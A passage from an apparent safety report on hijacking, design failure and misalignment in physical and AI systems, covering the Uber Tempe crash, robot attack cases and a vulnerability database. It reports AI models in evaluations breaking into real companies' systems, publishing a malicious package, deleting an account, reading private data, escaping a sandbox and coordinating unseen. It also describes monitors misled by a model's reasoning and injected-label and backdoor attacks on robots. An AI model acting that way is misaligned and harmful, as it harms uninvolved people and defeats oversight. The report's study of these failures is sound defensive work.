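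The sensors detected her in good time, from about 107 m away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed. Software needs at least two positions to work out how an object is moving:

velocity = (new position − old position) / time between them

After each change of classification, the software had only one position for the pedestrian, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to supply a second position, the software predicted that she would continue along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's test drivers routinely met people who did.

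### Why the car did not brake

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

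When the delay began, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. To stop in that distance it needed a deceleration of

v²/2d = 19.3²/(2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², although police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph and the impact energy to roughly a fifth. In practice the car would have done worse, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds.

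The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because its radars and the Volvo's used the same frequencies and the car's brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them, partly because a slower car gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

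Uber's software logged no sensor or system failure, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect. The delay lasted as long as Uber had specified. In the notation used for the mower, o contained accurate readings of a real person, g was the route Uber had chosen, and θ was the software Uber had installed.

The Tempe crash was a design failure. It was not hijacking, because no outsider was involved. Nor was it misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of an aim that its developers and users did not intend. Uber's engineers deliberately had the car prioritize smooth braking, even when a person's life was at risk, because they assumed the operator would deal with emergencies.

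### The operator who was supposed to take over

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the drive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing there while impaired by drugs. That ranking seems to understate Uber's responsibility. Uber's design relied on a human to step in during the emergencies the software could not handle, and the NTSB itself concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. They tend to get worse at it as the automation gets better, because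 they see fewer failures. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Its supervisors rarely looked at the cabin video, which could have shown them the phone. Uber could give a technical or practical reason for most of these decisions, but each one removed something that might have made up for a distracted operator.

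Uber later removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking on, and programmed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result is encouraging but not surprising, since Uber made the changes with this crash in mind.

### How Claude models broke into real systems

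*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in tests of how well Anthropic's models could attack computers. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left them connected. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

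In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library for most Python software. It expected the fictional target to install the package, but 15 real systems installed it in the hour or less before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One of the systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the live database of the company that owned it.

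Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its test attacking the right target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the test, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

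All four incidents were digital. Anthropic reports no physical injury in any of them, and nothing in its account suggests that the models reached equipment that could move.

### Why Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gave a milder first explanation. It treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and "arguably reasonably" took what they found for a simulation. Six weeks later, the company had changed its view and saw two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which they discounted evidence that the systems were real, and the other was recklessness, in which they kept pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

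The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the output it had received at each step, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%. Yet it still went outside the test in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If it had been acting on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour more. The model stopped trying to publish the package by its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was live on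 the public internet.

Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it took any action on the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. An explicit ban from the operator reduced the share to zero.

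In July, Anthropic presented the research model's decision to stop as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. The replays make it look more like luck. When replayed from the point where it had originally stopped, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 120 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 49%. If the chances were not independent, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

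Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked together, or tried to hide what they were doing. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe. It is much less certain what the models "believed". Tools for interpreting a model's internal activity gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 was less sure it was in a simulation than its writing suggested. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for a separate inquiry.

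Anthropic could not find a single cause in the models' training, but it now considers its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 a mistake. One version had been trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, partly because its staff found that version more usable. Uber made a similar decision when it switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. In both cases, a developer gave up a safeguard for a practical benefit and underestimated the safeguard's value.

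Newer models do better. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. Both rates probably overestimate ordinary harmful behaviour, because the test software actively tried to provoke the models. The models also believed that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

### Similar incidents at other companies

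A mistaken internet connection cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet and the model took unauthorised actions there.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, adds that the models had been helping one another through an internal message board without OpenAI's knowledge. Anthropic found nothing like this in its own incidents.

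Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. Gold identifies the model as Muse Spark in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google had confirmed similar break-ins by its Gemini model.

These cases are not fully independent. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the testing company Irregular, according to CTV News, and Irregular also ran the tests in which the Claude models got out. Some of the similarity may therefore come from Irregular's set-up rather than from the models.

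### What the break-ins mean for machines that move

Uber's car was programmed only to drive, and it failed at part of that task. The Claude models were good at their task but took it beyond its proper limits. Uber could make its car safer by making it better at recognising people, whereas making Mythos 5 better at breaking into computers would only have made it more dangerous.

For the owner of a system that a model breaks into, this is still hijacking, but the hijacker is an AI acting on its own reading of its task, and no person wanted that owner attacked. Anthropic says the models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. The Yarbo and Hookii mowers had similar weaknesses. A model that came across such a fleet while looking for its target might be able to command every machine in it, though no such case has been reported.

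Mistaking real mowers for simulated ones would be particularly dangerous, because a model might then see no reason to keep the blades still. When researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5% in one replay, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when they asked why it was continuing. Even a 1% chance matters if the possible harm is large. If a command would start the blades of 10,000 mowers, and there is a 1% chance that the mowers are real, the expected number of real mowers started is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

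Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards this belief because so much of their training happens in simulated settings. Robot developers also use simulators heavily, so a model that controls a robot could conceivably develop the same tendency, though nobody seems to have tested this. The question is becoming practical because Anthropic has begun previewing a standard for AI agents that operate physical devices in laboratories and factories.

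In another experiment, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three further steps since. A spoken order to keep away from people might similarly become less effective as a robot continues working.

A second AI model that supervises the first can also be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A collision-avoidance layer that works from distance readings alone is likewise unaffected by a model's reasoning.

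The tests lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic now uses monitors that can halt a run in progress, and says they reliably catch this behaviour. With a physical machine, the monitors would have to act before the model sent its first command to a motor, because after that there might be no more time to intervene than there was in Tempe.

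## How hijacking differs from harm caused by a system's own goals

A machine's control loop can be written as u = π_θ(o, g), where u is the command, o is the observation, g is the instruction, and θ stands for the software and learned parameters. When a hijacked machine causes an injury, an outsider has altered at least one of these four. In misalignment, no outsider has altered any of them, and the harm arises because training produced a rule with a goal its developers did not intend.

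In a design failure, again, nothing has been forged or tampered with. The machine has the right aim but lacks the means to achieve it, as in the Tempe crash. *RedVLA* (2026), a study of hazards from simulated robot arms, gives smaller examples. An arm told to put cream cheese in a basket mistook a knife on top of the cheese for the cheese and moved the knife. In other runs, an arm knocked over a wine bottle on its way to the right object.

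An investigator can look for hijacking by substitution. Let o* be what the sensors should have reported, g* what the operator actually asked for, and θ* what the developer's own work would have produced without interference. The machine should then have carried out

u* = π_θ*(o*, g*)

Investigators can ask what command the machine would have issued if every part of its control loop had been authentic. If that command would have been harmless, some part of the loop was false, and restoring the authentic parts one at a time should show which. This does not prove an attack, since a dirty lens can also falsify sensor data. If the command would have caused the same injury, an attacker isn't needed to explain it.

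The investigator must then determine whether the machine had the wrong aim or lacked the ability to achieve the right one. It helps to ask whether a more capable machine would have done less harm. Better vision would have helped the arm that picked up the knife, but not a machine that sees well and pursues the wrong aim. Gong and colleagues cite a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from reward hacking, in which a system scores well on an imperfect measure of success but does the real task badly. They found little systematic research on either problem in robots that run on large AI models.

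One recent experiment shows how hard it can be to distinguish hijacking from harm caused by a system's own goals. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested OpenVLA, which turns camera images and instructions directly into robot arm movements. When told not to do a particular task, such as putting a bowl on a stove, it did the task in 95 of 120 simulated runs and stalled in the other 25. In 92 matched cases, it did the task 76 times when forbidden to and 81 times when asked to, a difference that chance could explain.

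OpenVLA may not have learned what a prohibition means, because none of the ten instructions used to adapt it to these tasks contained one. The researchers could detect the word "not" perfectly in the model's early internal activity, but the word had no measurable effect on the goal. They treat such behaviour as a form of goal misgeneralization. It seems closer to a gap in training than to a rival goal, but the danger to a person standing near the stove is the same.

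### Classifying by intent and by origin

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's division of AI risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will, for example by overloading a power line that it did not know needed maintenance.
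- **Structural risks:** the harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Grouping risks by who has bad intent is useful because the remedies differ. A developer can keep hostile users away from dangerous capabilities, but a hostile AI system already has them. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering works well. The groups can overlap, and they do not cover every risk.

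The word "knowingly" is hard to apply to software. Shah and colleagues define it through intrinsic reasons, which are factors present in the system or its training, even if the system could not state them. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings the system was not told about. In their example, the system tells a normally funny joke to someone who turns out to be at a funeral.

This definition avoids guessing at a machine's beliefs, but it may be too broad. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. That behavior originated inside the system, and the designers would presumably not have endorsed the result, so the Tempe crash could count as misalignment if the definition is read literally. The narrower definition used here is more useful for machines that can injure people because it helps engineers determine whether to repair the system's goals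 or the means it uses to pursue them.

Some hijackings are also hard to classify as misuse. A forged motor command bypasses the AI system altogether, and a stranger who holds up a misleading sign is not the system's user. This difficulty matters less to Shah and colleagues, who are concerned with harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole.

An older scheme, Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), classifies dangerous systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or independently), which gives eight pathways. Hacking a working robot or lying to it is "on purpose" after deployment. Supplying it with unsafe training data is "on purpose" before deployment. An example of an environmental cause is a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used this scheme as the starting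 point for its own classification of AI risks by cause.

Yampolskiy reserves "independently" for systems that modify themselves. He counts a badly specified goal as the developers' mistake, so in his scheme much of what people call a machine's own goals would have a human origin. He considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind, because its designer can include every other type of fault. That is a good argument about the worst case, but it doesn't indicate how often each kind of harm will occur.

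Robotics researchers classify hazards in still other ways. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, distinguish context-dependent hazards from misalignment and from adversarial actors. They count as misalignment a case where a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes them, which would be a design failure in this report's terms. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that many failures come from neither a flaw in the language model nor a conventional attack. A plan can make sense in words but ignore friction or momentum, and a series of individually safe actions can lead to an unsafe state.

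### The case for starting from the unsafe command

Some safety engineers would consider the cause of the harm last. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, which extends STPA, an accident-analysis method, to deliberate attacks. Young and Leveson object to treating the threat as the cause of a loss and instead examine the system structure that let the threat do damage.

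The analysts first agree on the losses they must prevent, such as a crushed worker. They then draw the control loops and list the commands that could lead to such a loss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains how to find these commands by checking whether a loss could follow if the controller fails to give a command, gives it incorrectly, or gives it at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. After that, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe command, including intruders, broken sensors and confused operators.

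A speed limit that the main software cannot change would stop a robot arm from moving fast while a person is within reach, whoever or whatever gave the command. Similarly, a mechanical speed limit on the Natanz centrifuges could have protected them from overspeeding, whether Stuxnet or an operator's mistake caused it.

One advantage of the method is that designers control their own machine but not its attackers, whose plans they may never learn. It can also find accidents in which nothing breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a control loop can produce an unsafe command and a loss even when every component works properly.

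Listing a machine's unsafe commands in advance does not fully justify ignoring intent. An intruder, unlike a mechanical fault such as a worn bearing, can search for a command the analysts left out or disable a safety limit before sending a command. The list is also much easier to write for speed and force than for hazards that depend on what an action means in context. Sinha and colleagues give the example of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, and consider it infeasible to list all such constraints.

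STPA-Sec therefore seems the better starting point for designing a machine. After an injury, though, the owner also needs to know the cause, because it determines what to repair.

### One injury by five routes

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes beside a worker. It should slow to 0.25 m/s whenever its camera shows someone within reach. One afternoon it swings at 1.5 m/s and breaks the worker's wrist. At six times the permitted speed it had 6² = 36 times the kinetic energy. The following routes all lead to the same blow:

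- **Forged command:** an intruder on the arm's internal network sends the motors a false speed.
- **Spoofed sensor:** an attacker feeds the controller an old picture of an empty bench.
- **Injected instruction:** someone sticks a label on a box telling the arm to work at full speed, and its language model obeys.
- **Model backdoor:** a contractor tampered with the training data, so that the arm ignores people when a yellow mug is on the bench.
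- **Misaligned policy:** nobody interfered, but the arm learned the wrong rule.

In the last route, the developers gave the arm one point per box during training and deducted points whenever a floor sensor detected a person near the arm while it was moving fast. The sensor did not cover one corner. If slowing down for people in that corner reduced output by 40 boxes a day, a policy of slowing down for people everywhere would score 40 points a day less than one that made an exception for the corner. Training would therefore favour the second policy, under which the arm detects a worker in the corner but does not slow down.

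| Route | Whose aim explains the blow? | What would the logs show? | What would end the danger? | Do other copies share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged command | The intruder's | The controller ordered 0.25 m/s, but the motors received 1.5 | Removing the intruder and any software they left | Only if the intruder can reach them too |
| Spoofed sensor | The attacker's | The command fits the picture, but a separate camera shows a worker | Stopping the false signal; clean software alone would not help | They share the weakness, but each needs its own false signal |
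| Injected instruction | The label writer's | Genuine pictures, one of which contains the label | Removing the label, until someone adds another; reinstalling the same model would not help | Yes, if they read a similar label |
| Model backdoor | The contractor's | Genuine inputs and approved software; fast movement near people only when the mug is there | Replacing the model with one trained on clean data | Yes, if they use the same model |
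| Misaligned policy | No person's; only the aim the policy learned | Everything genuine; fast movement near people only in the corner | Retraining or replacing the policy | Yes |

Real logs might be less helpful, because an intruder with root access could change the controller's record to match the forged command. The plant would need a copy of the record that the arm's computer cannot edit.

What counts as "clean software" also depends on the attack. Reinstalling the maker's approved version removes anything an intruder left on the arm after forging a command, but after a backdoor attack, the approved version may itself contain the backdoor. A digital signature would not reveal the backdoor, because it confirms who released the model, not what the model learned.

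The plant's engineers might struggle to tell the backdoor from the misaligned policy, since neither involves an intruder on site and both would survive a reinstallation. To check, they could replay the scene with and without the mug, and with the worker in different places. Danger that depends on an object unrelated to the task suggests tampering, while danger that follows a gap in the scoring suggests a training error. But a careful attacker could choose a trigger that resembles such a gap. Sinha and colleagues note that roboticists often cannot inspect all the data behind the models they adopt, so the engineers may not have θ*, the model that would have existed without the tampering, to compare against.

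A design failure could look similar in the logs. If the camera software did not recognise a crouching worker, the arm would hit the worker while applying its speed rule. Better recognition would fix that arm, but the arm that ignores the corner needs a different scoring rule.

### When the causes mix

The backdoor in MuTRAP is a form of hijacking because an attacker plants it, but it works much like misalignment because the harmful aim is then part of the planner itself. The robot's owner needs to replace the planner and find out how the attacker got into the training process. Replacing the planner alone would leave the attacker free to tamper with the new one.

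An attacker who forges motor commands has to know which motors to move and how far, but one who injects an instruction, for example by writing it on a label, can leave those details to the model controlling the robot arm. A more capable model may therefore turn a vaguer instruction into a more effective attack. Even though the model plans the movements, the goal still comes from the attacker.

Attackers can also exploit a design fault. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang et al., 2026) describes commercial robots in which a large language model writes a reply and a second program turns the reply into movement. The movement may not match the reply, so a harmless reply can set off an action. One robot normally asked for confirmation before leaping forward, and another accepted only one action per request. A user could get around both protections through ordinary conversation,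 without access to the robot's software. The paper calls this mismatch "intent–action misalignment", but in the terms used here it is a design failure that becomes a route for hijacking once someone exploits it.

The two kinds of harm can also combine if a misaligned AI system hijacks another machine. In *Import AI 408*, Clark (2025) raised this possibility after researchers reported an undocumented backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Theories of AI catastrophe often involve a misaligned AI hijacking robots to act on the world, and he thought such a backdoor was exactly what it would need.

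No such takeover of a robot has been reported, though the Claude break-ins show that a model can enter real computers nobody asked it to attack. The hijacked arm's owner would face a forged-command attack, which closing the security hole would stop. The AI's developer would have a misalignment problem, and the same model might try to break into another company's machines the next day. For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues recommend combining the remedies from each area. That seems right here, since the robot's owner cannot retrain the AI and the AI's developer cannot patch the robot.

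### Remedies can work against each other

Making a machine follow instructions more faithfully should reduce misalignment, but it can also make the machine more useful to someone who supplies a false instruction. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this argument about future AI systems with general intelligence. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although some approaches could in principle avoid this.

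The robot arm's safety depends largely on what "faithful" means. An arm that obeys any text it reads becomes more dangerous as it gets better at obeying. An arm that obeys only its authorised operator, and slows down near people whatever it reads, could ignore the label and avoid exploiting the uncovered corner.

Connecting a fleet permanently to a network creates a similar conflict. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection would let the maker correct a misaligned policy on every machine at once, but it would also give intruders a permanent route to those machines, as Yarbo's remote access did.

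### Warning signs and scale

An intrusion may leave traces, such as an unfamiliar login, before anyone gets hurt, but somebody has to look for them. Menon and Vidalis, writing on safety and security law, note that a breach can continue unnoticed, whereas an accident is usually visible at once. A misaligned policy doesn't produce an unfamiliar login, and its movements may look as smooth as correct ones.

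The OpenVLA experiment shows why ordinary fault detectors can miss this. A monitor that checked for uncertainty in the model's actions flagged only 21% of the runs in which the arm did the forbidden task, presumably because the arm had learned to do that task well. A monitor that read the model's goal flagged all of those runs, but it also flagged every run in which the arm stalled, so it was no better than a detector triggered by the word "not".

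The goal monitor was more useful when Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction partway through a run. It flagged 88% of the runs in which the arm failed to comply and wrongly flagged 13% of those in which the arm complied. A separate monitor that used only the camera image and the instruction did about as well, which is encouraging for buyers who cannot inspect a model's internals. These results come from one model in one simulated scene.

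Developers can find a misaligned policy by testing the machine before sale, with no attacker involved, because the fault is already there. The arm's developers could have found theirs by placing a dummy in every corner. Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so a clean result is weaker evidence that they are safe. The same test would be of little use for assessing the risk of hijacking, which also depends on the network, the passwords and who can get near the machine.

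The causes also differ in how quickly harm can spread. Suppose 10,000 arms share the misaligned policy, and a worker stands in the wrong place near each arm once every 1,000 days. If this caused an injury each time, the fleet would injure 10 people a day. If the maker took a week to recognise the pattern and stop the arms, about 70 people would be injured. An intruder with access to the whole fleet could try to move all 10,000 arms in the same minute, at the busiest time of day, before anyone had learned of an injury. A backdoor could cause harm at either pace, depending on whether its trigger appears by chance or an attacker can deliver it everywhere at once.

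### Who is responsible

When a machine is hijacked, prosecutors can charge the intruder, as they did after the Triton attack, but this does not clear the manufacturer of responsibility. Fiat Chrysler had to recall the vehicles with the Jeep flaw even without evidence of a malicious attack.

If a robot arm injures a worker because of a misaligned policy or a design failure, no intruder shares the blame. Responsibility would have to fall on some combination of the companies that trained, sold and installed the arm, and perhaps the employer that put the worker beside it. Courts would probably divide it differently depending on the country and what each company knew. Logs would be important evidence, because without them a manufacturer could blame an intruder for its own training error.

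Investigators could also mistake a backdoor for a training error, which would shield the contractor in the example from legal responsibility. Yampolskiy warned that people might build malicious AI to commit crimes while avoiding that responsibility.

The law can also set different duties for the same machine. Menon and Vidalis contrast safety law, which emphasises preventing accidents, with security law, much of which concerns detection and forensics. Security law requires operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, but much depends on how much risk each organisation will accept. That may be reasonable when the risk is data theft, but a worker beside a robot arm bears a risk they did not choose.

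### Is a machine harmless unless someone hijacks it?

A machine that nobody built to cause harm can still do so without an outsider taking it over, as the Tempe crash shows. The Unitree G1 that kicked an engineer is another, minor example, if the report is accurate.

Even if Uber's car was badly made, it does not follow that a well-made machine would be harmless. If every injury counts as proof that the machine was badly made, the claim that well-made machines are harmless can never be wrong, and a buyer cannot use it to identify a safe machine beforehand.

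In none of the cases described so far did investigators trace a physical injury to an AI system pursuing an unintended goal. The evidence for such goals comes from simulations and from digital incidents such as the Claude break-ins. The lack of such injuries in these cases is only mildly reassuring, because AI models with much freedom to choose their own actions still control few powerful machines.

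There is also little record of injuries from hijacking. The attacks described here caused fires, an ammonia leak, burst pipes and emergency shutdowns, but no account reports a confirmed injury. Many of the attackers were researchers who took precautions, such as leaving the Yarbo mower's blades off. The Triton intruders apparently took no such precautions, but a fault in their software helped prevent a worse outcome.

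*Embodied AI* (2025), a study of risks and policy, cites several reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots arrived. It lists misspecified goals, misaligned behaviour, poor understanding of meaning and hardware faults as possible sources of accidents, but does not divide the injuries among them. The rise could also reflect a faster pace of work or more people working near robots, so injury totals for the wider economy do not show which cause matters most.

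Some hijackings may already have been counted as accidents. When an intruder stopped the turbine at the Polish heat and power plant, staff first blamed a contractor, and a factory with one injured worker would have less reason to suspect an attack.

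## What the attacks share and which safeguards hold

The table compares the seven cases in which an outsider took over a machine or steered its decisions. It leaves out the Tempe crash and the Claude break-ins, which no outsider caused.

| Case | Entry point | Path to the actuator | Access needed | Safety function | Machines exposed | Harm shown | Harm inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
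| Jeep Cherokee | Entertainment unit, over the mobile network | Altered firmware on a second chip, then the car's internal network | A phone on the same carrier | Shut-off for contradictory messages failed; low-speed limit held | 1.4 million recalled | Loss of drive in traffic; control of brakes and steering at low speed | A crash with injuries |
| Triton | Company's office network | Engineering workstation, then the safety controllers | Stolen credentials and a key left in "program" | Intruders infected the safety controllers, but fault checks still stopped the plant | One plant | Two emergency shutdowns | Explosion or toxic gas, if the process had also gone out of range |
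| Yarbo | Maker's remote connection and cloud | Robot's main computer | Internet access and one shared password | Nothing stopped the robot on contact in reverse; remote release of the stop button not demonstrated | More than 11,000 | Robot pinned a reporter, who was unhurt | Crushing, cuts |
| Unitree | Bluetooth set-up or the remote's radio link | Main computer, which also controls balance | Radio range | Researchers removed a software limit on movement | Unknown; the maker had shipped about 37,000 robots of all kinds | Punches at a dummy; one robot took over another | Injuries, a worm |
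| Mower, exoskeleton, window cleaner | Open debugging service, shared server login, open Bluetooth | Main computer or direct motor commands | Internet, local network or radio range | Not tested | 267 mowers online; others unknown | Window cleaner obeyed motor commands | Cuts, falls |
| CHAI | Camera, through a printed sign | The model's own decision | Somewhere to put the sign | No independent collision check in the tests | None in commercial service | Simulated drone chose the wrong roof | Crashes |
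| MuTRAP | Training of the planner | The planner's own steps | Training data, then a trigger word | Unknown | One laboratory robot | Toy knife used on an artificial hand | Cuts, burns |

In most of these cases, the intruder got in through a feature the maker had added for convenience or maintenance, such as a mobile connection, remote diagnosis or set-up by phone. The next component carried out the command without checking who had sent it. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels, which fits the Yarbo and Hookii cases well.

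CHAI and MuTRAP are the clearest exceptions, because every command came from the machine's own software, so a better password would not have stopped them. VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots, gave another example on stage in Taiwan. According to iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026), its researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart shape when shown a picture of a smiling woman. When they laid a leaflet with bold words about combat over the picture, the dog raised its fists instead.

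Triton is a different kind of exception because it took months of work against a single plant and is the only one of the seven attacks not carried out by researchers.

The attacks also vary a lot in how close the demonstrated harm is to the inferred harm. The Yarbo robot was already on top of a person, and the main missing step was to turn on the blades. The inferred harm from the exoskeleton is more speculative, because nobody has shown that an outsider's command would trip a wearer.

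### The robot vulnerability database

Seven cases are too few to show how common such weaknesses are. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hackers' conference, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives the group's first figures, from data up to 16 November:

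- An attacker could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only 8 required touching the hardware.
- Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) were open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- It judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety.

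The first figure includes AI software as well as robots, so it is the easiest to misquote. The figure for fixes may understate how much has been repaired, because a maker can fix its cloud service without announcing it. It may also overstate how well robots are protected, because a published fix does nothing for a robot whose owner never installs it.

A buyer would most like to know how many of the 255 flaws need no login, can hurt someone and have no confirmed fix, but the published shares do not give that number. If the three properties were unrelated, it would be about 27 (255 × 0.655 × 0.318 × 0.502), but they probably are related.

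VicOne helped build the database and has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", but the community's own description on CTFtime, which lists hacking contests, names the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory as organisers of its "village". These ties are no reason to doubt the counts, but the judgement about physical safety depends more on who makes it.

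Somebody has to make that judgement, because the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of flaws, does not. A CVE entry holds an identifier, a brief description and references, but nothing on risk or impact, according to *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a forum post about an earlier project. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) had described that project, which is separate from the 2026 one, in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*.

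### Why counts of flaws are not rates of injury

A rough estimate of injuries from hijacking would look like this:

injuries per year ≈ machines exposed × attacks per machine per year × P(attack succeeds) × P(injury, given success)

The formula does not include the number of known flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker has sold 10,000 mowers and attackers try one in 1,000 of them each year. Suppose also that half the attempts succeed and one success in 50 injures somebody. That gives 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 injuries a year. If researchers found ten more flaws, the success rate and the injuries could at most double, because half the attempts already succeed. Publicity about the flaws might attract more attackers, but no database records that.

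The number of reported flaws also rises when people search harder. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026. One reason is that AI can find flaws faster and at lower cost than people can, as Geller (2026) describes in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. Many of the newly published flaws had probably existed for years, so the doubling does not mean that machines became twice as dangerous.

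A high severity score doesn't mean that anyone has used the flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a flaw in the Unitree Go2 with a score of 9.4 out of 10 and no known exploitation as of 24 October. The only death among the cases in this report would not appear in the database, because nobody exploited a security flaw in Uber's car.

### Separate credentials, signed updates and divided networks

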